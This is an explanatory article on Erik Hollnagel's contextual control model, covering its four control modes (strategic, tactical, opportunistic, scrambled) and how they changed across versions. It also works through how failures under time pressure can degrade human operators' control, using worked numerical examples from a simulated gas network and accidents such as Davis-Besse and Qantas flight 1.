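# Hollnagel's account of how control degrades from strategic to scrambled

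## What control means and the four modes Hollnagel describes

The contextual control model, or COCOM, is a psychological model of how people choose their next action while trying to keep something under control, such as a reactor, an airliner, a gas network or a forest fire. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist who works on industrial safety, published it in his 1993 book *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control*. He argued that people choose in one of four ways, which he called control modes, depending on the situation. In the strategic mode, a person looks well ahead and weighs several goals. In the tactical mode, the person follows a known plan or procedure. In the opportunistic mode, the person acts on whatever happens to stand out, and in the scrambled mode the choice is close to random. People move down through these modes when time runs short and actions fail, and back up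 when things go better.

Human reliability analysis, the field in the book's title, is the part of engineering risk assessment that deals with people. To estimate how likely a nuclear plant is to have an accident, an engineer needs failure rates for the pumps and valves and something comparable for the control room crew. *Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) describes the typical case as a crew with fairly clear goals that works from written emergency procedures and learns what is going on almost entirely from instruments and alarms.

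Analysts at the time mostly used one of two methods. The first broke the task into small actions, gave each an error probability and combined the numbers. In the simplest version, the steps are independent, so a task of 20 steps with a 1 percent chance of error at each has a 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, chance of being completed without error. The second method treated the task as a whole and read the crew's chance of success off a curve that depends mainly on how much time the crew has.

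Dougherty criticised both task decomposition and the time curves. Analysts had no rule for when to stop dividing a task into subtasks, so they could not say what the basic unit of reliability was. The time curves do not account for anticipation. Operators of a pressurised water reactor with a leak know that the first supply of cooling water will run out, and that an alarm will then tell them to recirculate water from the sump. Timing their response from the alarm is wrong because they have been expecting it, and timing it from the leak is also wrong.

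Dougherty's most telling case is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators departed from an emergency procedure that no plant had ever carried out, because they were busy with a contingency plan that would make it unnecessary. The plan worked, and the utility later rewrote the procedure to match what they had done, but the regulator kept the plant shut for 14 months over the violation. An analyst who only counts completed and skipped steps has to score this as a failure. Dougherty thought an adequate method would have to account for what the operators believed and intended, and he listed Hollnagel's "contextual" approach as a new method that might do so, though it could not yet produce numbers.

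### Why Hollnagel gave up the fixed sequence

Hollnagel objected to models that treat thought as a sequence of steps, a type he called the procedural prototype. In these models, the operator monitors, detects a change, diagnoses it, evaluates it and acts, and feedback then restarts the sequence. *Modelando a ordem da ação humana* (Hollnagel, 2000), a Portuguese slide version of his chapter "Modelling the orderliness of human action", summarises his case against them.

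Four mental functions, observing, identifying, planning and acting, can follow one another in any order. Someone may observe twice and then act, or plan, act, and only then identify the problem. Five steps allow 4^5 = 1,024 different sequences, and nobody can tell beforehand which one will occur. Afterwards there is only one sequence, and it's easy to find a reason why each step led to the next. Hollnagel objects that procedural models present this sequence, seen in hindsight, as the mechanism that produced the behaviour. Dougherty made much the same point about task analysis, arguing that its linear sequences come from looking at performances that have already finished.

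Procedural models are also normative because they treat one sequence as the natural way to do the job. A modeller using the contextual alternative doesn't assume in advance that any order is more proper or more likely than another, and looks to the situation to explain how the person picks each next action.

Hollnagel's main example of a procedural model was the step-ladder model of Jens Rasmussen, another Danish safety researcher. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2001) report in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* that he argued operators don't control a plant by repeatedly going up and down such a ladder, and that models of this kind can't explain how flexible and varied operators are. This criticism was a bit hard on Rasmussen. In the proceedings edited by Johnson (2002), *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*, Neelam Naikar and Alyson Saunders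 chose the same ladder for analysing aircraft accidents because its users can start at many points, skip rungs and jump from one part to another.

This defence is limited because a ladder with enough shortcuts permits nearly any sequence, so it can't explain which one a person takes on a given day. Hollnagel wanted to directly model what determines the sequence.

### What control is

In another paper in Johnson's volume, Björn Johansson, Hollnagel and Åsa Granlund repeat a definition that Hollnagel and two co-authors gave in 1995. Control means that unwanted deviations from the desired course of a process either don't occur or stay as small as possible. By this standard, a driver who drifts a little and corrects is in control, but one who hits another car is not.

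The definition assumes that somebody knows the desired course. In a power plant, the designers have built it into the alarms and displays. In a forest fire, Johansson and colleagues point out, it can change within the hour. At first the desired state is a fire that is out, so crews dump as much water as they can. If the wind turns, the desired state may become that nobody gets hurt, and a commander who missed the change could keep crews fighting the fire when they should be evacuating people.

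Noticing a deviation takes knowledge as well. In their driving example, a novice overlooks the odd noise and slight unsteadiness of a soft tyre because basic handling takes up all their attention, while an experienced driver hears it at once. Acting ahead of disturbances (feedforward) would be enough to stay in control only if a person knew every disturbance that might come, so people also have to correct after the event (feedback).

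Hollnagel also uses "control" in a second sense. Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012), in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, describe it as the orderliness of performance, meaning how systematically a person or team chooses actions. In this sense, people are in control if they can keep to a mode when something disturbs them or return to it afterwards. The control modes describe the people running the process, whereas the 1995 definition is about the process itself. People can have one kind of control without the other, as when a panicking operator operates the right valve by luck or a crew with a good plan still loses control of the plant. The model is useful to the extent that such cases are exceptions.

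### Competence, control and constructs

Hollnagel builds the model from competence, constructs and control. Competence is everything the person could do. Stanton and colleagues report that the 1993 book divides it into an activity set and a template set. The activity set holds the actions that the person can carry out and that make sense in the circumstances. The template set holds the plans, procedures, rules and rules of thumb that can guide those actions. Constructs are what the person knows or assumes about the situation. Information-processing psychologists would call them mental models, schemas or representations. Control connects competence and constructs, and is the way the person gets from many possible actions to the next one.

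The separation lets Hollnagel explain how the same person can perform well one day and badly the next without having forgotten anything. During a panic, an operator who knows the leak procedure by heart still has it in her template set, but she isn't choosing her actions from it. The separation also allows for a different kind of failure, in which the operator plans carefully from a false construct, such as the belief that an open valve is shut.

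The parts work in a loop, which Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) draw for an airliner cockpit in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*. The crew's understanding of the situation leads to an action. That action, together with anything else disturbing the flight, produces events and feedback, which change the understanding that guides the next action. They trace the idea to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who in 1976 described perception as a cycle in which people look for information based on what they already expect.

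### The four modes

In *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues illustrate the modes with their observations of the managers who keep a large airline's flights running. On a quiet day, a manager may compare many ways of keeping delays down, but on a busy day with major disruptions, the manager may simply apply one sweeping measure, such as running the entire fleet an hour late.

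The 1993 book uses four features to describe such differences. *Human Cognition Modelling in Air Traffic Management Safety Assessment* (Blom, Daams and Nijhuis, 2001) lists them as the number of goals a person considers at once, whether the person has a plan to draw on, the event horizon, and the mode of execution.

The event horizon is how much of the past and future people consider when they make a choice, and Hollnagel measured it in steps. A chess player and an air traffic controller can both have a horizon of three moves, even if those moves take the chess player an hour and the controller ninety seconds. The mode of execution is how far people carry out a plan before they check it. It ranges from feedforward, where they continue until a set checkpoint or an interruption, to feedback, where they check the result of every step.

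In the strategic mode the event horizon is wide. The person thinks about higher-level goals, including goals on hold that must be resumed and goals that experience suggests will soon arise. The person bases choices on predictions and considers what an action requires and what else it will affect. Lindbom and colleagues note that people with plenty of time can search widely for information and compare the alternatives properly.

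In the tactical mode, a person follows a known procedure, rule or plan more or less closely, and their planning is limited in scope or range. They can only have a plan if the situation is familiar. In the 1993 wording that Feigh and colleagues quote, the person looks past the most pressing needs of the moment, but their options remain close extrapolations from what is already in view. Plenty of competent work is probably tactical. Feigh and colleagues suggest that air traffic controllers, who focus on the near term, normally work tactically and leave strategic decisions to traffic flow managers.

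In the opportunistic mode, the operator chooses actions based only on the present situation, and mostly on its most conspicuous features. The operator responds mainly to alarms, lights and noise, and otherwise acts largely from habit. He or she is likely to take the first acceptable option, if there is one to be found, and considers no more than one or two goals.

Scrambled control is the extreme at which control is zero and nobody can predict the next action. Stanton and colleagues give the example of a sudden, unfamiliar accident that the operator doesn't know how to handle, and so reacts to impulsively or even in panic. Hollnagel calls the choice of action "random", but this is best read as random with respect to the task. Lindbom and colleagues give staying physically unharmed as the kind of basic goal that survives when time is very short. An operator running for the door has that goal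 and a sensible way of reaching it, but the action has nothing to do with controlling the reactor.

Hollnagel and David Woods, an American researcher with whom he wrote *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), put the modes in a table that both Lindbom and colleagues and Woltjer and colleagues reproduce:

| Mode | Number of goals | Subjectively available time | Choice of next action | Evaluation of outcome |
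|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | From models and predictions | Elaborate |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | From plans and experience | Detailed |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | From habit and association | Concrete |
| Scrambled | One, not necessarily relevant to the task | Inadequate | Random | Rudimentary |

"Subjectively available time" is the time people believe they have left to act, which can be more or less than they really have. The last column, on evaluating outcomes, covers how people judge whether their last action worked. In the 2000 chapter, these judgements become more detailed as control increases, from simple success or failure, to the immediate effect on the goal, to possible side effects and delayed main effects. Evaluation can be difficult even for a calm operator because, as Blom and colleagues mention,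 many processes respond slowly and their instruments can be ambiguous.

Lindbom and colleagues sorted the model's variables into those an observer can see and those an observer can't, and they put all four columns of this table in the second group. An observer can see whether a team looks for information, compares alternatives, follows a procedure, or lets a loud signal distract it from what it was doing. They added a questionnaire to cover the rest. Similarly, Woltjer and colleagues didn't use the number of goals as a main indicator of a flight crew's mode, because they found the concept too hard to define. So when researchers report that a team was "in the tactical mode", they are making an inference that involves a good deal of judgement.

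### One pressure alarm, handled four ways

Stanton and colleagues built a simulated gas network for an experiment, and its rules are useful for comparing the modes. Four operators each run one area. Pressure must stay between 10 and 38 bar, preferably near 10. Gas comes in at a steady rate through a regulator, while customers draw it off unevenly. When they draw less than comes in, the operator can leave the surplus in the pipes, which raises the pressure, move it to a storage holder, or turn the regulator down. But the team should use the holder as little as possible and finish the day with as much gas in stock as it started with, and changes in the overall flow into the four areas carry heavy financial penalties.

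Now suppose (the alarm is invented, the rules aren't) that the pressure in the North area reaches 36 bar and is still climbing.

A strategic operator treats the alarm as information about the rest of the day. She looks at when demand fell and whether it is likely to recover, and sees that the South area is running short. If South takes in exactly as much extra gas as North gives up, the total flow doesn't change and there is no penalty. She agrees this with her colleague in South, works out how it will affect the closing stock, and makes the change. Later she checks the pressure in both areas.

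A tactical operator correctly follows the procedure for high pressure: turn the regulator down one notch, wait, read the gauge, and repeat. He confirms that the pressure is responding. But his procedure covers only one area, so he doesn't ask what the other three are doing, and the resulting change in total flow causes problems for the team.

An opportunistic operator sees a flashing number and sends the surplus to the holder, because that worked last time. The pressure drops, the alarm stops, and he turns to whatever is flashing next. He hasn't noticed that the holder is now nearly full and won't have room for the next surplus.

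By the time the operator is in scrambled mode, alarms are going off in two areas and somebody is shouting. He turns the regulator down, turns it back up before the first change has had time to take effect, lets gas out of the holder, which makes things worse, and silences the alarm. If the pressure does come down, he doesn't know which of these actions lowered it, or whether any did.

The strategic, tactical and opportunistic operators all cleared the alarm, and North's pressure ten minutes later would not distinguish them. They differ in what they took into account and in how prepared they are for the next disturbance, which is why Hollnagel defines a mode by how people choose an action and not by whether it succeeds.

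### Regions of a continuum

In a 1993 passage quoted by Feigh and colleagues, Hollnagel treats control as a continuous dimension, with a great deal of control at one end and little or none at the other. The four modes are characteristic regions along this dimension rather than separate categories. A flight crew can therefore be mostly tactical with some opportunistic habits, and Woltjer and colleagues classified some of their crews this way.

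To calculate with the modes, researchers have to put numbers on this dimension. Feigh and colleagues asked people to rate themselves from 1 to 10, with scrambled at 1, opportunistic at 4, tactical at 7 and strategic at 10. Woltjer and colleagues used a scale from 1 for scrambled to 4 for strategic, and gave 2.75 to a crew that was tactical but slightly opportunistic. Woltjer and colleagues themselves call their scale highly simplified. Averages of such numbers deserve some caution, because both scales space the modes equally and nothing in Hollnagel's descriptions supports that.

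Two accounts based on the 1993 book differ on whether people use opportunistic control deliberately. Blom and colleagues say that opportunistic operators take a chance because they lack the time or means to do better, not because they are deliberately exploring an alternative. Stanton and colleagues say that people sometimes do use opportunistic control deliberately, to probe an unusual problem and try out solutions, and that this is "explorative control". The accounts conflict if each is meant to cover every case, but the more natural reading seems to be that the harried operator is the standard case and the explorer a special one.

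A technician with an hour to spare who flips a switch to see what happens may be doing the most intelligent thing available. A harried operator who does the same is in a quite different position, but an observer who records only that each tried something conspicuous without a plan would put them in the same category.

In 1993 Hollnagel wrote that strategic control should be more efficient and robust, and called it "the ideal to strive for". By 2005, according to Lindbom and colleagues, he and Woods no longer ranked the modes but judged each by whether it fit the circumstances, and they saw moving between modes as part of how people adapt. Feigh and colleagues also read the model this way, and say that someone who misjudges the available time may pick a mode that can't produce a result in time. The later view is more convincing, because an operator who has thirty seconds and starts comparing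 six alternatives isn't showing good control.

### What changed between versions

Hollnagel reworked the model several times, and authors who cite COCOM aren't always describing quite the same thing. Blom and colleagues report that the 1993 version has two separate lists. The first describes a mode by its number of goals, availability of plans, event horizon and mode of execution. The second gives factors that change the mode, namely subjectively available time and the outcome of the previous action. Blom and colleagues introduce these two as obvious candidates among several factors, so the second list was open-ended. Hollnagel's own wording supports this, since in a passage that Feigh and colleagues quote from page 194 of the book, he attributes a change of mode to conditions in the situation and in the person taken together.

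The 2000 chapter has a single list of five parameters: the number of goals, subjectively available time, the choice of the next action, the evaluation of the outcome, and the control mode itself. Plans remain as part of competence and as the basis of tactical choice. The event horizon remains in the description of the strategic mode, but it is now a long horizon in time, whereas it was measured in steps in the earlier version. The mode of execution isn't on the list.

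The number of goals seems to have changed from part of the description of a mode to one of the things that determine it. The change is smaller than it looks, because goals could already affect the mode through time in the 1993 version. Blom and colleagues explain that in this version, people's sense of how much time they have depends on how many goals they are pursuing, the tasks still waiting, the changes they expect in the process, their level of arousal and how familiar the situation is. A diagram in *Cyber Ergonomics Cognitive Models*, a set of TU Delft lecture slides, also has a box for the number of current goals and credits the whole drawing to the 1993 book. This is weak evidence, since the boxes match the 2000 diagram almost one for one and a lecturer may have put the older date on a later drawing. Most likely, goals were an influence from the start and Hollnagel had listed them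 as a separate one by 2000.

The table's treatment of time changed between 2000 and 2005. In the 2000 version, the tactical and strategic modes both have "adequate" time, so time alone couldn't explain why one person follows a procedure and another thinks further ahead. In the 2005 version, the strategic entry is "abundant", and every step up in control comes with a step up in time. The later table therefore makes time seem more decisive than the earlier one did.

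Two offshoots have similar names. In 1998 Hollnagel turned the modes into a reliability method, CREAM (the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), which gives each mode a range of error probabilities, such as 0.1 to 1 for scrambled. Woltjer and colleagues report that he has since called the method "obsolete". The 2005 book added the extended control model, in which people run four control loops at the same time, from setting overall targets down to moment-by-moment adjustment. These loops are layers of activity, and a crew works on several of them at once whatever its control mode.

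In all the versions, people with more control consider more goals, as the table shows. Yet having more goals to deal with makes people feel that they have less time, which ought to lower their control. Both can be true if "number of goals" refers to two quantities, the number of demands the situation makes and the number the person is still taking into account. A fire officer with six urgent demands who can think about only one scores high on the first and low on the second. Hollnagel uses the same phrase for both, so a researcher testing whether goals affect the mode has to decide which to count.

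## Hollnagel's argument that failures use up time and so lower control

Hollnagel thought that people who run short of time can lose control of what they are doing, and that losing control can in turn lose them more time. If both are true, a single failed action can start a decline in which each failure makes the next more likely. This would explain how a competent crew goes from one mistake to a string of them without becoming less skilled.

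Hollnagel worked on the idea for more than a decade, and the 1993 book already has the basic loop. In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau describe control as a cycle of intentions, actions and outcomes, which they credit to his 2002 paper "Time and time again". According to Lindbom and colleagues, Hollnagel and Woods treat available time as a main parameter in determining which mode people are in, in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005).

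### From one failure to the next

When an operator following a plan takes an action that doesn't work, the attempt uses up time and leaves the goal no nearer, and possibly further away. An operator who opens the wrong valve, for instance, has to close it before starting on the right one. Stanton and colleagues, paraphrasing the 1993 book, describe someone already in the scrambled mode who does the wrong thing. The goal moves further away, the time that already seemed to have run out gets even shorter, and the person panics.

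The operator now feels short of time, and he may feel he has lost more of it than the attempt took. An action that took 20 seconds could leave him feeling that he has lost a minute, because a failure can change several of the things that Blom and colleagues list as shaping people's sense of time. The task is still waiting, the process has moved on, the operator is more agitated, and the plant has just behaved in a way he didn't expect.

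He then spends less time thinking. Lindbom and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry search for less information, find it harder to predict what will happen, and have no time to evaluate what their last action achieved. They may also be unable to use a time-saving procedure, because they have to assess the situation first to know which procedure applies.

In his 2000 chapter, Hollnagel lists what people can consider when they choose an action, from its surface appearance, through its main effect and the conditions it requires, to its side effects and consequences for other goals. As people lose control, they consider fewer and fewer of these. Neerincx and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce such a change. In evidence accumulation models, a person decides once the evidence reaches a threshold. Time limits may lower this threshold, making decisions faster but less accurate.

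The next action is then more likely to fail. An operator who hasn't checked an action's preconditions may choose one that can't work yet, and an operator who ignores side effects may solve one problem by causing another. Stanton and colleagues report that people make the most errors in the scrambled mode, fewer in the opportunistic mode and fewer still in the tactical mode. If the action does fail, the operator has to choose another with less time than before.

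Time can also run short less directly. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau write that a driver who is out of control is unlikely to get the outcomes he intended and likely to get others he didn't expect. Lindbom and colleagues point out that unexpected events can use up time by disrupting what people are doing. Together, these claims imply that people who lose control create some of their own interruptions. This can happen even when an action succeeds. For instance, the opportunistic gas operator who filled the holder will have less time to deal with the next surplus.

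A hurried action had this kind of result when Qantas flight 1 landed at Bangkok in September 1999. The Boeing 747 came in a little too high and too fast in a heavy thunderstorm. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to abort the landing, then changed his mind while the first officer was adding thrust. In his haste, the captain put his hand over the first officer's and pulled back the thrust levers, but he moved only three of the four. Because one engine was still at power, the automatic system treated the landing as a take-off and disengaged the brakes, and neither pilot noticed for a short but important time. The aircraft slid along the wet runway and off the end.

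The captain's hurried action and the missing check fit Hollnagel's account well. But the crew also didn't know that the manufacturer's manuals stressed reverse thrust on wet runways, and neither pilot knew how bad the weather had become. They might have run off the runway even if they had been calm.

Some links in this loop are less certain than others. A failed attempt certainly uses up time, and it plausibly makes the person feel more hurried. It's more doubtful that a hurried person then thinks less. Feigh and colleagues cite studies in which people who felt short of time put in more effort to keep their performance up. A person who can still put in more effort may therefore fail several times before dropping to a lower mode. Hollnagel's 2000 diagram also separates direct effects from indirect or potential ones, so he didn't treat every link as automatic.

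### The way back up

The loop also works in the other direction. According to Stanton and colleagues, a correct action immediately brings the person nearer to the goal, which makes the available time seem longer and increases control. An operator with one fewer task has time to check the gauges properly before choosing the next action. That action is then more likely to work, which gives him more time.

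An operator's first success in regaining control may be pure luck. He then has to notice that the action worked, and in scrambled mode he notices only conspicuous changes. He would probably notice an alarm stopping but probably not a slow improvement on a chart across the room, so he might keep trying things and undo the improvement.

An operator can also believe he has succeeded when he has not. If he silences an alarm without fixing its cause, he will feel that he has more time and may start to plan carefully while the pressure keeps rising. In Hollnagel's account he has moved up a mode, but the plant is no safer. The account also does not settle how much improvement people need before they move up, so the builders of computer models later had to set switching thresholds.

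### Time needed and time available

For people to stay in control, the time they need must not exceed the time they have. In his later work, Hollnagel had separate parameters for the time to evaluate the situation and the time to select an action, and compared both with the available time. Performing the action takes time too, so the full condition is:

T(evaluate) + T(select) + T(perform) ≤ T(available)

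If the left side is larger, the person acts too late, after the situation has changed. A driver at 90 kilometres per hour covers 25 metres a second, so an obstacle 100 metres ahead is 4 seconds away. At half that speed it is 8 seconds away, which gives the driver twice as long to think and brake, even though the driver is no quicker. *Feedforward Control in Dynamic Situations*, a thesis proposal on time and control, makes the general point that "fast" and "slow" describe a relation between the controller and the process being controlled.

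The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because people with plenty of time can still do the wrong thing. It also has to hold again for every new action, so an operator who meets it comfortably now may not meet it five minutes later.

The time needed depends on the mode, ranging from a long time spent evaluating and selecting actions in strategic control to almost none in scrambled control. Moving down a mode can therefore make an action fit into the available time, and is often sensible, but the shortcut also makes the action less likely to work. Hollnagel's loop depends on this trade-off, because otherwise a shortage of time would make people act faster without making them fail more often.

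### When people misjudge the time

The condition concerns the time actually available, but people choose how to act based on how much time they think they have. Stanton and colleagues say this belief depends on the time actually available, how fast the process changes, the person's competence, the organisation's support, and the interface. An experienced operator with a clear display and a colleague to call could reasonably feel less rushed than a novice with the same two minutes.

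Blom and colleagues add that the estimate can be anything from a detailed calculation to a gut feeling. A good estimate also takes time, so hurried people presumably rely more on gut feeling. If so, people's sense of time is least reliable when they most need it.

Someone who underestimates the time available will hurry unnecessarily, while someone who overestimates it may evaluate the situation very well but never get to act on that evaluation. Until the deadline arrives, the second person looks more in control to an observer. Researchers who want to test the loop therefore have to measure how much time people feel they have as well as how much they actually have. If they only shorten the deadline, they can't be sure how much shorter it feels.

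### More goals

Every added goal brings more to evaluate, select and perform, while the available time usually stays the same. The size of the increase depends on whether people can work on the goals at the same time. Blom and colleagues combined Hollnagel's control modes with psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory that people have several separate mental capacities. People who lack the time to do tasks one by one have to do several at once, and tasks that use the same capacity then interfere with each other.

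It's easier to divide attention between something seen and something heard than between two things seen. The theory also predicts that an air traffic controller can respond to each change in an aircraft's state without losing track of the overall radar picture. People may confuse two similar tasks, but sometimes they can merge them into one. The time needed for two goals can therefore be close to the sum of their separate times or well below it.

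Some driving goals take little effort and others take a lot. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau note that a skilled driver can keep the car in its lane with little effort or attention, even while overtaking and thinking about the fuel level. But a change in one goal can affect the others. A driver who learns that she has to arrive earlier may change her plans and start making riskier manoeuvres. These leave less time for each correction, which makes steering harder.

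People in lower modes consider fewer goals and so need less time, which can also slow the loop. An operator who forgets about costs and closing stock has only the pressure to think about and may handle it quite well. He gains from this only if the neglected goals can wait. If neglecting them sets off alarms ten minutes later, he has only postponed the shortage of time.

### Late and ambiguous feedback

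In some industrial processes, the effects of an action don't appear for hours, so the operator can't tell at once whether it worked. *Feedforward Control in Dynamic Situations* concludes that people have great difficulty with processes that respond slowly or have "dead" time between action and response.

Delay can make a successful action look like a failure. Suppose an operator turns the regulator down, sees the pressure still rising and turns the regulator down again. Both changes then take effect and the pressure falls too far, which gives him a new problem.

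A new event can also hide a failure. If customers happen to draw more gas just after the operator has done something useless, the pressure drops and he credits himself. In his 2000 chapter, Hollnagel includes telling feedback apart from new events among the things people have to do when they evaluate an outcome. Blom and colleagues mention a further difficulty, that the rules for interpreting an indication may be unclear.

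A hidden failure doesn't lower control straight away. The operator feels no shortage of time, so he stays in the tactical or strategic mode and keeps planning from a false belief. When he discovers the failure, he may suddenly find himself several minutes behind, with several later actions to undo. Delayed feedback could therefore turn a gradual decline in control into a sudden collapse. An observer would see a calm, well-organised crew lose control for no obvious reason, because the failure that started it had happened a quarter of an hour earlier.

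### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and the gas network from the previous section. The pressure in North is at 36 bar and rising by 1 bar a minute, so the operator has 120 seconds before it passes the limit of 38. A full cycle takes her 90 seconds (40 evaluating, 30 selecting and 20 acting) and succeeds 90 percent of the time. A hasty action takes 20 seconds and succeeds 50 percent of the time. We assume for now that she sees the result at once, that a failed action does no harm, and that the attempts are independent.

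She starts with a full cycle. If it fails, she has 30 seconds left, which is enough for one hasty action. She fails only if both attempts fail, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. If the pressure were rising by only two-thirds of a bar a minute, she would have 180 seconds and could fit a second full cycle. The chance of failure would then be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

In the 120-second case, her chance of failing rises from 10 percent on the first attempt to 50 percent on the second, which is one turn of Hollnagel's loop. In the 180-second case, it stays at 10 percent and the loop doesn't occur. Her skills and first mistake are the same in both cases.

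Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

| Situation | What she does | Chance of overall failure |
|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | Full cycle, then a hasty action | 5% |
| 180 seconds | Two full cycles | 1% |
| 180 seconds, but she believes she has 120 | Full cycle, then a hasty action, then gives up | 5% |
| 120 seconds, but she believes she has 180 | Full cycle, then a second one that she can't finish | 10% |
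| 120 seconds, gauge runs 60 seconds late | One full cycle | 10% |
| 180 seconds, gauge runs 60 seconds late | Full cycle, then a hasty action | 5% |
| 120 seconds, and a failed action doubles the rate of rise | One full cycle | 10% |

In the last case, the pressure is at 37.5 bar when the first cycle ends. At 2 bar a minute, it covers the remaining half bar to the limit in 15 seconds, which is too little time for even a hasty action. The late gauge also leaves her no time to act in the 120-second case, because she learns of the failure 30 seconds after the pressure has passed the limit.

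A second alarm raises the chance of failure more than any of these. Suppose she has 180 seconds and two separate problems, and gives each one full cycle. Her chance of solving both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance that she fails to solve at least one is 19 percent, compared with 1 percent when she had a single problem.

The same numbers raise a problem for Hollnagel's argument. With 120 seconds, she could skip the careful cycle and make six hasty attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.5^6, or about 1.6 percent, which is lower than the 5 percent chance of failure if she starts carefully. Over a long period, haste would be the worse method only if each 20-second action succeeded less than about 40 percent of the time. Haste can therefore lower the success rate per action without being harmful, because hurried people also get more attempts.

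Trial and error works well when the attempts are independent and harmless and the results appear at once. Control rooms often don't meet these conditions. An operator who hasn't evaluated the situation may try the same wrong idea six times, and if all her attempts depend on one hunch, her chance of failure stays at 50 percent, the same as for a single attempt. If the gauge lags by 60 seconds and she waits for each result, she can make only two hasty attempts in 120 seconds. She then fails 25 percent of the time, whereas one careful cycle fails 10 percent of the time. Hollnagel's argument is much weaker for tasks like trying keys in a lock than for slow processes in which mistakes have serious consequences, where it is strongest and which he mostly wrote about.

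### When the loop spirals and when it stops

The operator in the example has one problem and one deadline, so her control can't keep declining for long. A longer decline requires a series of problems in which each success or failure changes the time she has for the next one.

Suppose a success adds G seconds to her available time and a failure takes away L seconds, after allowing for the time the attempt took. If p is the probability of success, her available time changes on average by pG − (1 − p)L per attempt. She gains time if p is greater than L / (G + L) and loses it if p is smaller.

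If a success gains her 60 seconds and a failure loses her 90 (these figures are also invented), she breaks even at a success rate of 90 / 150, or 60 percent. Working carefully, with a 90 percent success rate, she gains 45 seconds per attempt on average. Working hastily, with a 50 percent success rate, she loses 15. The same operator doing the same job therefore gets further ahead as long as she has time to be careful, but a run of bad luck that forces her into haste can make her fall further behind.

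If each failure lost her only 40 seconds, the dividing line would be 40 percent. She would then gain an average of 10 seconds per attempt even when working hastily, and would tend to recover without help. She would also recover if haste lowered her success rate from 90 percent to only 70, rather than 50, because 70 is above the line in both cases. A spiral therefore requires that failures lose a lot of time compared with what successes gain, and that haste lowers the success rate below the line.

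How much a failure lowers control depends largely on the process. A forest fire grows while the crew deals with a mistake, so they have less time left and need more of it to fight the bigger fire. A broken pump that has already stopped gets no worse during an hour of failed repairs, so the failure changes neither the time needed nor the time available unless somebody has set a deadline.

People may also regain time regardless of what they do. A chess player whose clock adds 30 seconds after every move may play badly in a hurry, but always has at least 30 seconds for the next move. Without the added time, a player can run so low that even good moves come too late. Many jobs are more like chess with added time than they seem, because the evening traffic thins out or the wind drops, and an overloaded crew may then recover without doing anything especially clever.

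These are averages, and a single success can matter a lot. If a hasty operator happens to succeed twice in a row, she gains 120 seconds, enough for a full 90-second cycle, and may then stay careful. A careful operator can also fail twice and never recover. Hollnagel's argument therefore implies that failures should cluster when time is tight, and that the clusters should be shorter or absent when people have time to spare. It doesn't imply that every failure leads to a collapse, or that similar crews will end up in similar states.

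### What people can do about it

The most direct remedy is to slow the process down. In the worked example, slowing the pressure rise from 1 bar a minute to two-thirds of a bar lowers the chance of failure from 5 percent to 1 percent. A driver does the same by braking in fog. The go-around that the Qantas captain ordered and then cancelled would have given his crew another approach and time to correct their height and speed. Such measures usually use extra fuel, cause delay or reduce production, and people have to accept these losses before they know whether they needed the extra time.

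People can also prepare their responses beforehand. If training and a good checklist cut the operator's evaluation from 40 seconds to 25 and her selection from 30 to 15, a full cycle takes 60 seconds. Two cycles then fit into 120 seconds, and her chance of failure is 1 percent, the same as if she had an extra minute. But a checklist saves time mainly on selection. She still has to find out what is wrong, because a prepared response to the wrong problem will fail.

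Dropping goals reduces the time needed right away. Feigh and colleagues list task shedding among the known ways people cope with stress. The airline manager who runs the whole fleet an hour late does something similar, giving up on punctuality so that he has a problem he can solve. With two alarms and 180 seconds, the gas operator could ignore the less important alarm and spend both cycles on the main one. This would reduce her chance of failing at the main problem from 10 percent to 1 percent, but nobody would be dealing with the other, so it is a good choice only if that problem can wait or doesn't matter much.

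A colleague can take over some of the goals instead. Feigh and colleagues describe how air traffic controllers who can no longer manage the traffic get a second controller to work alongside them. They interpret this as a way to keep the first controller in the tactical mode when the volume of traffic would otherwise force him into the opportunistic mode. The first controller has to brief the second, which takes time he may no longer have, so help is probably more useful before the first failure than after the third.

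Designers can also make hasty actions safer, since people will sometimes work in a hurry. Feigh and colleagues propose a display that puts the most important information in the centre, where an opportunistic user will see it, but still lets a user with more time search widely. If such a display raised the success rate of the gas operator's hasty actions from 50 to 80 percent, her chance of failure with 120 seconds would drop from 5 to 2 percent, even though her time and control mode were unchanged.

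Finally, people can get better information about time. An operator who wrongly believes she has 120 or 180 seconds would benefit from a countdown to 38 bar. The countdown would have to allow for changes in how fast the pressure rises, and it might frighten an operator who was coping well without it.

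## Other explanations of why performance breaks down under pressure

On 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant lost the water that normally feeds its steam generators, and an operator went to a back panel to start the auxiliary supply by hand. The panel had ten buttons arranged in pairs. He needed the fourth pair from the top, for low water level, but pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure. The automatic system reacted as if a steam line had broken and shut off the steam generators, so they still got no water.

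Hollnagel could attribute this mistake to hurry, but Dougherty gives details that fit other explanations just as well. The operator had little training on the panel and had never pressed these buttons, even in a simulator, because his company's simulator didn't have them. The layout was also confusing, and the utility had already told the regulator it planned to change it. People who are short of time are often also dealing with something unfamiliar, doing several things at once, or frightened, and psychologists and safety researchers have used each of these conditions to explain breakdowns in performance.

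### Unfamiliar situations

Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule or procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no rule fits, and the person has to reason from an understanding of how the system works, state a goal, and test possible plans against it, mentally or by trial and error.

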